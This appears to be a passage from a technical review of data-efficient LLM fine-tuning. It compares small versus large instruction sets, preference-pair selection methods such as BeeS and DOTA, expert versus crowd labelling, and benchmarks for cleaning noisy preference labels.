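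Models trained on larger datasets have scored higher. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, against 56.7 percent for the best version of s1. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to design a set of 1.2 million examples. A model wrote all the answers, but people wrote some of the questions. They compared the set with other datasets, including LIMO and a later version of s1's data, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each, and their recipe did better at every scale. The final model scored 53 percent on AIME 2025. An earlier model in the series, trained on 114,000 examples, scored 25 percent, though the final model had a better recipe as well as more data.

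These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different models and tasks. LIMO beat an early OpenThoughts dataset on a 32-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematics, while the later OpenThoughts set beat LIMO on a 7-billion-parameter model that also had to learn code and science. A small set looks best when the model is strong and the task is narrow. Mallen and Belrose likewise found that larger models needed fewer labels.

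Wrong answers did little harm in reasoning data. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions in s1's 1,000 examples to be correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways to filter out bad answers, and none improved results significantly. The quality of the reasoning mattered more. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels by how clearly they explained and checked each step. A model trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst. Paying experts to check final answers may therefore bring little benefit for reasoning data. This probably does not apply to factual questions, where the answer is most of what the model learns.

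The strongest 2026 evidence for small sets comes from training on the same examples repeatedly. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of training updates fixed, so ten passes over 1,000 examples, for instance, would be compared with one pass over 10,000. More passes over the smaller set gave substantially better results across all the models, benchmarks and data sources in the study. The paper leaves the reason as an open problem, and the best size depends on the model and the data, so a team has to find it by trial. Repetition saves the cost of producing more examples, but it doesn't save compute because the number of updates is the same.

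This finding also means that in other comparisons, a large dataset that gets only one pass may lose because of the training schedule rather than its contents. LIMA's training, by contrast, ran for up to 15 epochs.

*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) gives an example of how automatic selection can reduce training data and compute. A model trained on 1,000 selected medical examples came within 0.6 percent of one trained on the full curated dataset. Another model, trained on 5,000 mathematics examples, matched OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on 89,000, and used 53 times less compute. But OpenThinker-7B is an early model in the OpenThoughts series and scored 25 percent on AIME 2025, less than half the final model's score, so the small set did not match the best result in the series.

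A 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to draw out reasoning and that structure and quality matter more than scale. This is fair when the model already has the ability, but the OpenThoughts results suggest that it is too strong for a team that wants the best possible small model.

### How win rates can flatter style

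Much of the evidence for small sets comes from LLM judges, which give higher scores to the qualities that small sets teach best, such as a helpful tone, clear structure and plenty of detail. These scores can be misleading. In the earlier table, IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score, but its average was almost 12 points below random choice. On SQuAD, a reading test with short factual answers, it scored 17.0, against 87.9 for balanced random choice. Ivison and colleagues point out that training on text from GPT models raises AlpacaEval scores, which may explain part of the gap.

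The effect was similar with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B. With training data that RDS+ selected for its resemblance to Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 for balanced random selection. But its average across all seven tests was lower, at 67.3 compared with 74.7, so a team that looked only at the LLM judge's scores would have chosen the model that did worse overall.

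People can be misled in the same way. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters and LLM judges scored these models nearly as high as ChatGPT, but the training did not improve results on standard benchmarks and sometimes lowered them. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study in which LIMA's examples did worse than the full Alpaca set on tests that did not use an LLM judge.

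Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so length alone might explain the results of Zhao and colleagues. They tested this by making the competing models write answers of similar length, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long examples. People told to ignore length preferred it to the full Alpaca model in 71 percent of 425 comparisons. This is good evidence that the gain over Alpaca was real, but the human study did not include LIMA or AlpaGasus, so it does not settle whether choosing examples by length is better than careful curation. On a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, LIMA's examples raised the base model's average from 53.1 to 55.9 percent, while the long examples raised it by only about one point.

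No single test is enough to choose a training set. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, IFD beat another selection method, DEITA, on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A team should use at least one test with checkable answers for each skill it cares about, and compare its small set with a random one of the same size.

### What a thousand examples leave out

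Some skills take many examples to learn. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained software agents, which fix faults in real programs over many steps, on up to 60,000 examples. The share of problems solved rose from 6.2 to 57.8 percent as the dataset grew, and the gains became small only after about 48,000 examples. Fewer, well-chosen examples might have been enough, but the results showed no sign of the plateau seen in LIMA's chat experiments. The agents also needed fewer steps per problem, about 94 instead of 115. Repairing software requires many different behaviours, whereas writing a polite, well-organised answer is nearly the same behaviour for every prompt.

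Larger sets also contain more of the unusual cases. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) identified the solution methods in reasoning datasets and counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often. To meet this threshold, a method must appear in at least 10 percent of a set of 1,000 examples, but in only one of every 10,000 examples in a set of a million.

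A simple calculation shows how easily a small random sample misses a rare situation altogether. If the situation makes up a share f of users' requests, the chance that n random examples contain none of it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − f)^n

If a situation comes up in one request in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. With 10,000 examples, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. But one example among 10,000 may not teach the model much, and a curator who knows about the situation can add several examples of it to a small set.

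LIMA shows how well this can work for a known gap. The 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed in only 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. The base model could evidently already hold a conversation, and 30 examples were enough to show it the format, but someone had to notice the problem first.

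Similarly, a selection rule that favours one kind of chat can discard much of what helps with other languages. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, IFD scored 39.5 on TydiQA, 11 points below balanced random choice, and training on the data that resembled Arena Hard cut Llama 3.1's score from 68.8 to 49.4. Adding examples in every language may not be necessary, though. LIMO's 817 examples included no Chinese problems, but training on them raised a Qwen model's score on China's national college entrance mathematics from 72.1 to 81.0 percent. Qwen models come from a Chinese company and already handle the language well, so the training again drew out an existing ability. The result is therefore weak evidence about languages that the base model barely knows.

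The evidence for small sets is weakest on safety. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of refusing all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With only 10 such prompts, the true rate of safe responses to them could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. The model was more likely to fail when the harmful purpose was implicit. For example, when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food without anyone noticing, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

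More examples of plain refusals would probably not have fixed that answer, because the model had to recognise the purpose behind an ordinary-sounding question. Later work on selection offers little guidance, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues analysed safety. A team that cuts 100,000 examples to 1,000 based on these results has no evidence about how the model will handle the harmful requests covered by the 99,000 examples it removed.

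## How far can a small set of preference labels go?

A team can shrink a preference dataset before paying for labels, by choosing which pairs people should judge, or afterward, by training on only the best few thousand pairs.

### Choosing among labelled pairs

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeeS, a selection method that ranks pairs by reward margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Tests by Wang and colleagues on HH-RLHF suggested that labels with large positive margins are usually right and those with strongly negative margins are usually wrong.

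BeeS combines margins from two scorers. The external margin comes from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The implicit margin is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores, computed with a 3-billion-parameter language model first trained on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. The two margins often conflict. In UltraFeedback, some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones.

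BeeS turns each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, on a linear scale that starts at a margin of −2 and ends near the top of the dataset's range. It then combines the two probabilities:

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Suppose the scale ends at 8. A margin of 6 becomes a probability of 0.8, so a pair with a margin of 6 from both scorers gets a combined probability of 0.94. If one margin is 6, the combined probability drops to 0.5 when the other is 0, and to 0 when the other is −2. The team trains on the pairs with the highest combined probability.

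The argument for large margins is that wrong labels make the learned preferences too weak. Suppose judges prefer one kind of answer 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, that kind of answer gets only 73 percent of the labels, and the model learns a gap of about 1. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. Selecting for large margins removes many reversed labels and exaggerates the preferences that remain, which offsets the shrinkage.

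On UltraFeedback and its variants, training on 6,000 pairs, about 10 percent of the data, produced better models than training on the full set. Deng and colleagues report an improvement of 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives both the raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Length-controlled, full set | Length-controlled, BeeS | Raw, full set | Raw, BeeS |
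|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 17.3% | 19.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 28.6% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 18.0% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 39.7% | 46.2% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B Instruct | 50.0% | 50.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% |

The range of 3 to 8 points is based on the better of the two measures for each model. On the length-controlled measure alone, the gain ranges from 8.0 points for Mistral to 0.2 for the largest model Deng and colleagues tested.

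The method clearly beat random selection, which many selection methods for instruction data fail to do. Trained on 6,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B Base reached a length-controlled win rate of only 12.3 percent. But the method's advantage over using the full set depends on the dataset. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after training on different selections.

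| Training pairs | TL;DR (summaries) | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 with large external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 with large implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full set | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

On HH-RLHF, BeeS did no better than the full set but needed far fewer pairs. Each scorer failed on one dataset when used alone, so combining them mainly protects against relying on the wrong one. On TL;DR, even 2,000 random pairs beat the full set, so some of the apparent benefit of selection there may come from training on less data rather than better data.

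Smaller subsets can work but are riskier. When Deng and colleagues loosened the DPO setting that keeps a model close to its starting point, training on 3,000 pairs worked as well as training on a full set 20 times as large. But with the same setting, two models trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs sometimes produced garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data avoided the problem.

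BeeS needs the labels to compute the margins, so it saves compute but not labeling. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback took about nine hours on four chips, or 36 chip-hours. Counting operations as before, scoring every pair and then training on a tenth of them takes about a third of that compute. This saves around 24 chip-hours, or at most $72 at $3 per chip-hour, so the reason to use BeeS is that it produces a better model.

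UltraMix is a much larger selection, built from five public preference datasets. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt's quality, difficulty and type of task, and a reward model score both answers. They kept pairs with good prompts in which the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one and scored well compared with the rest of its dataset. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs, 37 percent fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets.

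This first mixture beat TuluDPO by 0.2 points for a Llama model and 0.9 for a Qwen model, averaged over 14 benchmarks, but did worse on code and instruction following. Djuhera and colleagues suspected that strict filtering had removed useful examples. They added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 more that involved finding information or reasoning, some of them with prompts of only average quality. The final set of 190,000 pairs is 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and beat it by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. It also outperformed TuluDPO on the six other models tested, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

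The last 3,000 pairs alone raised Llama's average by 0.7 points. A filter that scores each pair separately cannot detect that the dataset has become short of one kind of task, so a team should compare the mix of tasks before and after filtering.

### Do similar models inflate the gains?

GPT-4 scored the original answers in UltraFeedback, a reward model helped BeeS select pairs, and GPT-4 then judged the trained models. If these models share biases that people lack, selection will strengthen those biases and the judge will give higher scores to answers that reflect them.

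The results on human-labelled data do not settle how much this matters. BeeS brought no gain over the full set on HH-RLHF but a very large one on TL;DR. Perhaps the TL;DR labels are very noisy, or perhaps GPT-4's judgments of summaries and the reward model's are closer to each other than to the human labels. A human evaluation could distinguish these explanations, but Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges.

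A judge's score can be badly misleading. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested harmlessness training with online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. Models trained against a small, weak judge often won more than 90 percent of comparisons with their starting versions, but some of them also lost more than 10 points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger judges produced lower win rates and smaller drops in test scores.

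UltraMix is less exposed to this problem because most of its benchmarks have checkable answers. However, Djuhera and colleagues revised the recipe after seeing the first mixture's scores on the same 14 benchmarks, and most of the final advantage appeared after the revision. Results for six more models suggest that the recipe transfers, but those tests used the same benchmarks. The gain on new tasks could be smaller.

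### Expert labels on confusable ads

A team that has not yet bought its labels can save far more by choosing carefully which items to label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google tested this by training small Gemini models to recognise ads that break a rule, such as a ban on clickbait. The task is policy classification, with a yes or no for each ad, rather than preference training, but it involves the same choice between many cheap labels and a few expert ones.

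A language model, given only a description of the rule and perhaps a few examples, first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. Software then groups similar ads within each category and finds where clickbait groups overlap benign ones. From these overlaps it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels, since the model's labels are probably unreliable there. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it prioritises those that cover more of the collection.

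Experts labeled the selected ads. Google used a random part of their labels to measure how well the model agreed with them, and the rest to fine-tune it. The next round began with the fine-tuned model. Google stopped after five or six rounds, when the models were no longer improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

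The correction matters because most ads are benign. Two people who each call 95 percent of ads benign would agree about 90 percent of the time even if they labelled at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts.

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Agreement between experts |
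|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

For the larger model, a few hundred expert labels raised agreement by 55 to 65 percent. The smaller model did equally badly with either dataset, which suggests that it was limited by its own ability. The best result was still well below the agreement between experts.

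The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In the published experiments, the reduction was about 220-fold to 400-fold.

The financial saving would be smaller still, because expert labels cost more and two experts rated each ad. Including the ads used for evaluation, the two tasks needed about 650 and 400 ads, or 1,300 and 800 ratings. If each rating takes five minutes of a professional's time, at $10.75, the labels cost roughly $14,000 and $8,600. A crowd worker at $10 an hour who takes a minute per ad costs about 25 cents per label, including the vendor's share, so 100,000 crowd labels would cost $25,000. If the worker needs only 20 seconds, the crowd labels cost about $8,300 and the saving disappears. These are estimates, because Google did not publish its costs. A smaller set is also quick to replace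 when the policy changes.

The clean-equivalent formula would not have predicted this result. The crowd's kappa against the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. When the two categories are about equally common, kappa is roughly 1 − 2e, so 100,000 crowd labels should be worth about 35,000 clean labels on the easier task and 17,000 on the harder one. Yet fewer than 500 expert labels gave better results. The crowd may have made systematic errors, or the confusable ads may have been far more informative than ordinary ones.

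Another possible cause is the balance of the data. About 5 percent of the ads in the crowd's datasets broke the rule, compared with 40 percent in the experts' datasets. The experiment changed the labellers, the choice of ads and this balance at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. A team with a large crowd-labelled set could first try rebalancing it, which costs almost nothing.

Krause and Chang report that, in their work, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when kappa was above 0.8. If two categories are equally common, this means two experts must agree on more than 90 percent of the items, even though the process picked those items for being confusing. Few preference tasks come close to that level of agreement. For example, the two people who checked Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed on only 80 percent of ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

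### Choosing which pairs people judge

Researchers can use the model being trained to help choose which preference pairs to label. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B write eight answers to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. They computed the model's implicit margin for each pair, then compared labelling the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, and a random pair.

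The smallest-margin pairs produced the best models and the largest-margin pairs the worst. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset gave the same order. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to a set of 15,000 made the model worse. On pairs with small margins, the model ranked the answers correctly only about 55 percent of the time, so it still had much to learn from them. Over three rounds of labelling and training, small-margin selection kept improving the model, while random selection helped only at first.

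Yang and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing a total of 30,000 prompts among the three rounds.

| Prompts in each round | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 in every round | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

The paper recommends spending more of the budget in the early rounds, because a better early model writes better answers for later rounds. This is plausible, but the differences are small for a test with 805 questions, and the two judges disagree about which schedule is best. The safest conclusion is that a team should not save most of its budget for the end.

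In this study, a reward model supplied all the labels instead of people, partly because Yang and colleagues thought human labels might be inconsistent. They also assumed that every pair costs the same to label, though they acknowledge that some are harder than others. If a close pair takes a person twice as long to judge, a fixed budget buys half as many labels for such pairs.

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an active method that first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks the pairs with the *largest* implicit margins. Pairs of this kind did worse than random for Yang and colleagues. Across several models of up to 7 billion parameters, the active method gave no meaningful gain in win rate, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. These results are a good reason to avoid that method, but they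 are little evidence against small-margin selection.

The active method's one benefit was that it kept the scores of Gemma-2B, the weakest model, almost unchanged on standard tests. With random selection, Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed, losing an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched a conventional method that used 200,000. At $0.50 a label, that would save $90,000. Labelling would take 8 weeks instead of 80 at the 2,500 labels a week that Liu and colleagues managed.

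The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each estimate how likely a judge is to prefer one answer over another. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge labels the pair on which the 100 estimates differ most. Both models update after every 64 labels. Much of the gain comes from this constant updating, since a version that updated just as often but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional method. To use this method with human annotators, a team would need people who can label about 300 small batches in sequence, because each batch depends on the one before.

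Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels could match a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. This projection extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. The feedback came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same simulator scored the final models on new prompts, so the tenfold reduction may be smaller when people do the labelling.

### Are close pairs worth labelling?

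BeeS discards pairs with small margins, while Yang and colleagues pay to label them. Label quality partly explains the difference. In DPO, a pair with an implicit margin of zero has a weight of 0.5 whichever answer the label favours. If 95 percent of the labels on such pairs are right, the net weight towards the better answer averages 0.45. If only 55 percent are right, it averages 0.05, and by the clean-equivalent formula each label is worth a hundredth of a clean one.

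Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin are less useful to label. At a margin of 3, a reversed label has about twenty times the weight of a correct one, so errors in 5 percent of the labels cancel out the other 95 percent. Close pairs are therefore the best ones to label when the labeller is reliable.

An unreliable labeller can make preference labels harmful as well as useless. Someone who cannot tell which of two answers is better may fall back on length or a confident tone, which produces systematic errors. Yang and colleagues had a labeller that never contradicted itself, but the public datasets that BeeS filters contain many doubtful labels. In HH-RLHF, when reward models scored two answers almost equally, GPT-4 matched the original labels barely more often than chance. For Google's confusable ads, the experts agreed closely with one another, but the crowd often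 disagreed with the experts.

The methods also measure different margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two kinds of margin can give opposite advice about the same pair. They score each pair as follows:

alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin of the current model|

A pair scores high when a reward model rates its two responses clearly differently and the model in training has not yet learned that difference. In tests on two models, training on the top 40 percent of pairs by this score worked better than selecting pairs by either margin alone or at random.

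Ignoring the signs of the margins protects against some wrong labels. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favour of the wrong answer, and the language model's was 5.5 in favour of the correct one. The signed difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average signed difference, which would rank this mislabelled pair near the top of the list. The formula above gives it 0.7, below that formula's average of 1.3.

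This can be consistent with BeeS, which favours large implicit margins, because the two methods compute the margins with different models. BeeS uses a separate small model trained on a sample of the dataset, so a large margin is additional evidence that the label is right. Huang and colleagues use the model they are about to train, so the margin shows how strongly that model already prefers the chosen response. A team could reasonably select pairs that have a large margin on the separate model and a small one on the model to be trained.

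In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly object that large-margin selection keeps pairs the model has already learned and that, in online training, it requires generating answers to every prompt before discarding most of them. Their system, DOTA, groups similar prompts, tests a few from each group and generates more answers only where they seem useful. It matched the results of training on all the data while using about a third of the compute.

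DOTA favours pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. The model learns the most from these pairs when the labels are right, but a pair with a reversed label looks exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model as the labeller, but a team with noisy human labels would risk selecting its worst labelling errors.

| Method | Pairs it favours | Source of the labels in the tests |
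|---|---|---|
| BeeS (Deng and colleagues) | Large margins from a reward model and a separate small model | Existing human and model labels |
| Alignment potential (Huang and colleagues) | Large margin from a reward model, small margin from the current model | Reward model |
| Small-margin selection (Yang and colleagues) | Small margin from the current model | Reward model |
| DOTA (Zhang and colleagues) | Current model finds the rejected answer more probable | Reward model |
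| Uncertainty-guided selection (Asghari and colleagues) | Estimates of the preference differ most | Simulator based on a reward model |

A small margin can also mean that two answers are equally good, which leaves nothing to learn from comparing them. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt for classifying a comment as positive or negative. "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are equally good answers, so a label on that pair would be wasted. Their system instead picks "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning. Their simulator sampled each label in proportion to its preference, so close pairs got noisy labels, as they would from people. Measuring how much the estimates differ from one another helps to avoid such pairs, because 100 estimates can all rate two answers as equal.

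A team can test its labellers before deciding whether to buy labels for close pairs. Two people could judge the same 200 close pairs, with the option of calling a tie, for as little as $200. If they make independent errors at the same rate, each label is worth 2 × agreement − 1 clean labels. At 82 percent agreement on the pairs without ties, that is 0.64, and close pairs are a good purchase. At 55 percent it is 0.10, and the money would be better spent on clearer pairs or more qualified judges.

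## What does cleaning a whole preference dataset buy?

A team that has 100,000 noisy pairs can have machines check them all for less than $100. Whether that improves the model depends on how noisy the labels were and what the team does with the pairs it distrusts. The best evidence comes from PrefCleanBench, a benchmark in which Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods under the same training conditions.

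### How the 13 methods work

Two of the methods use an LLM judge. GPT-4o scores both answers in a pair from 1 to 10, and the pair is suspect if the rejected answer scores higher.

Two more use the reward gap, another name for the reward margin. They train several reward models on the dataset itself and average the gaps, as Wang and colleagues did with HH-RLHF. The pairs with the smallest gaps, 10 to 40 percent of the dataset, are suspect.

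Another four use votes from six public reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher. One version of the rule requires at least four votes against the label, and a stricter version requires all six.

The other five are rules of thumb. Two ignore the labels and keep 6,000 prompts, chosen either because a tagging model gave them many tags or because their tags add variety. Three use IFD, which measures how much a prompt helps a model predict an answer.

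Most of these rules come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with prompts that invite harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on the chosen answers and DPO on the pairs. The win-tie rate comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of each model with one trained on the uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table shows the average reward for the main methods. These rewards can be compared only within a column.

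| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
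| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with many tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with varied tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods, however, cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of 52 tests, including 8 of 13 on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 13 on UltraFeedback.

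The win-tie rates look more favourable, partly because ties count as successes. On UltraFeedback, every method scored between 58 and 69 percent, even though most lowered the reward.

Yeh and Li give no error bars, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues trained ordinary DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run. On an 80-prompt test, the win rate averaged 41.3 percent with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, although only the seed had changed.

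On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected roughly halved the reward, while removing every pair that a majority rejected, including those same pairs, raised it by a third. This result is especially hard to explain. Training on this dataset may be unstable, so the drop to 3.179 from flipping labels probably overstates the damage.

The main result is better supported. When Yeh and Li scored the same models with two other reward models, majority removal came first in six of the eight comparisons. But they used reward models both to select the data and to score the results, so the scores may reflect preferences that reward models share but people don't. The only human check covered 50 comparisons on HH-RLHF, where people and GPT-4o largely agreed.

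Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30 percent of a dataset works best, a share close to published noise estimates for HH-RLHF. Their results support this only weakly. They varied the share removed for two methods on four datasets, and 20 or 30 percent was best in five of the eight tests by win-tie rate, but in only three by average reward.

### Why removing usually beats flipping

Five of the rules have both a removal version and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The earlier point that deletion is wasteful assumed an auditor who makes no mistakes, so this result doesn't contradict it.

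When a team flips every label that a judge disputes, it ends up with the judge's labels for the whole dataset. The original labels no longer matter, and the error rate becomes the judge's own. Removal keeps only the pairs on which the judge and the original annotator agree. If the annotators err at rate e and the judge at rate m, independently of each other:

share kept = (1 − e)(1 − m) + em

error rate among the kept pairs = em / share kept

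Suppose 20 percent of 100,000 labels are wrong and the judge errs on 15 percent of pairs. Removing every pair where the judge disagrees with the label leaves 71,000 pairs, 4.2 percent of them mislabeled, but also discards 12,000 correctly labeled pairs. By the clean-equivalent formula, the remaining data is worth about 60,000 clean pairs, compared with 49,000 if those labels are flipped instead and 36,000 with no cleaning.

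| Judge's error rate | Value after flipping, any dataset | Value after removal, 20% of labels wrong | Value after removal, 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81,000 | 73,000 | 90,000 |
| 15% | 49,000 | 60,000 | 79,000 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 47,000 | 68,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 29,000 | 51,000 |
| No cleaning | n/a | 36,000 | 81,000 |

For the noisier dataset, flipping is best only if the judge errs on fewer than about 9 percent of pairs. Many judges err far more often. UltraFeedback's own reward model, for example, was only 66 to 71 percent accurate, as Djuhera and colleagues point out. For the cleaner dataset, even a judge that errs on 15 percent of pairs does slightly more harm than good, which may be why so many methods failed on HelpSteer2. People and models often misjudge the same close pairs, so the real gains from removal are likely to be smaller than those in the table.

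Many bad pairs also can't be fixed by swapping their labels, because neither answer is good. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote rejected and 50 that it kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers to these prompts were generic or invented.

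Voting among reward models works better than using a single judge. When both answers in an HH-RLHF pair were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The reward models tended to disagree on these pairs, so voting was more likely to remove them.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) found a similar benefit from agreement in preference data for grammar correction. Four annotators judged 50 pairs on which three LLM judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched the LLM label in 77.4 percent of the unanimous cases and 57.9 percent of the split ones. The second figure is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so labels for split pairs would teach a model very little.

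Flipping makes more sense when there is strong evidence that a label is wrong. On HH-RLHF, flipping the unanimously rejected labels gave a reward of 6.842, compared with 6.278 for removing those pairs. Similarly, when preparing a few hundred clean pairs, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flipped a label only if three different LLMs all judged it wrong.

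Djuhera and colleagues tested removal by dropping every pair in which a reward model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, which removed 20 to 30 percent of the pairs in most of their datasets. The average score over 14 benchmarks, which mostly have checkable answers, rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models. The gains are modest, but they do not depend on a reward model's scores for the final answers.

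Of the recipes for combining the five datasets, only the full one beat TuluDPO, the best single dataset. The same filter used alone produced a mixture that scored about 2 points below TuluDPO. A recipe that filtered for prompt quality and task but left out that filter also scored below TuluDPO.

### Do the gains carry over to other models?

Yeh and Li repeated the test of majority removal with seven other training algorithms. Including the DPO results, cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. In the worse of the two exceptions, training with CPO on HelpSteer2, the average reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305, even though the win-tie rate was 70.5 percent.

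Changing the base model mattered more. Yeh and Li trained four more models with DPO, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Cleaning raised the reward for all four on HH-RLHF (by 0.7 to 1.4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (by 1.4 to 2.7). On UltraFeedback, the reward rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other two. On HelpSteer2, it fell for three and was almost unchanged for the fourth.

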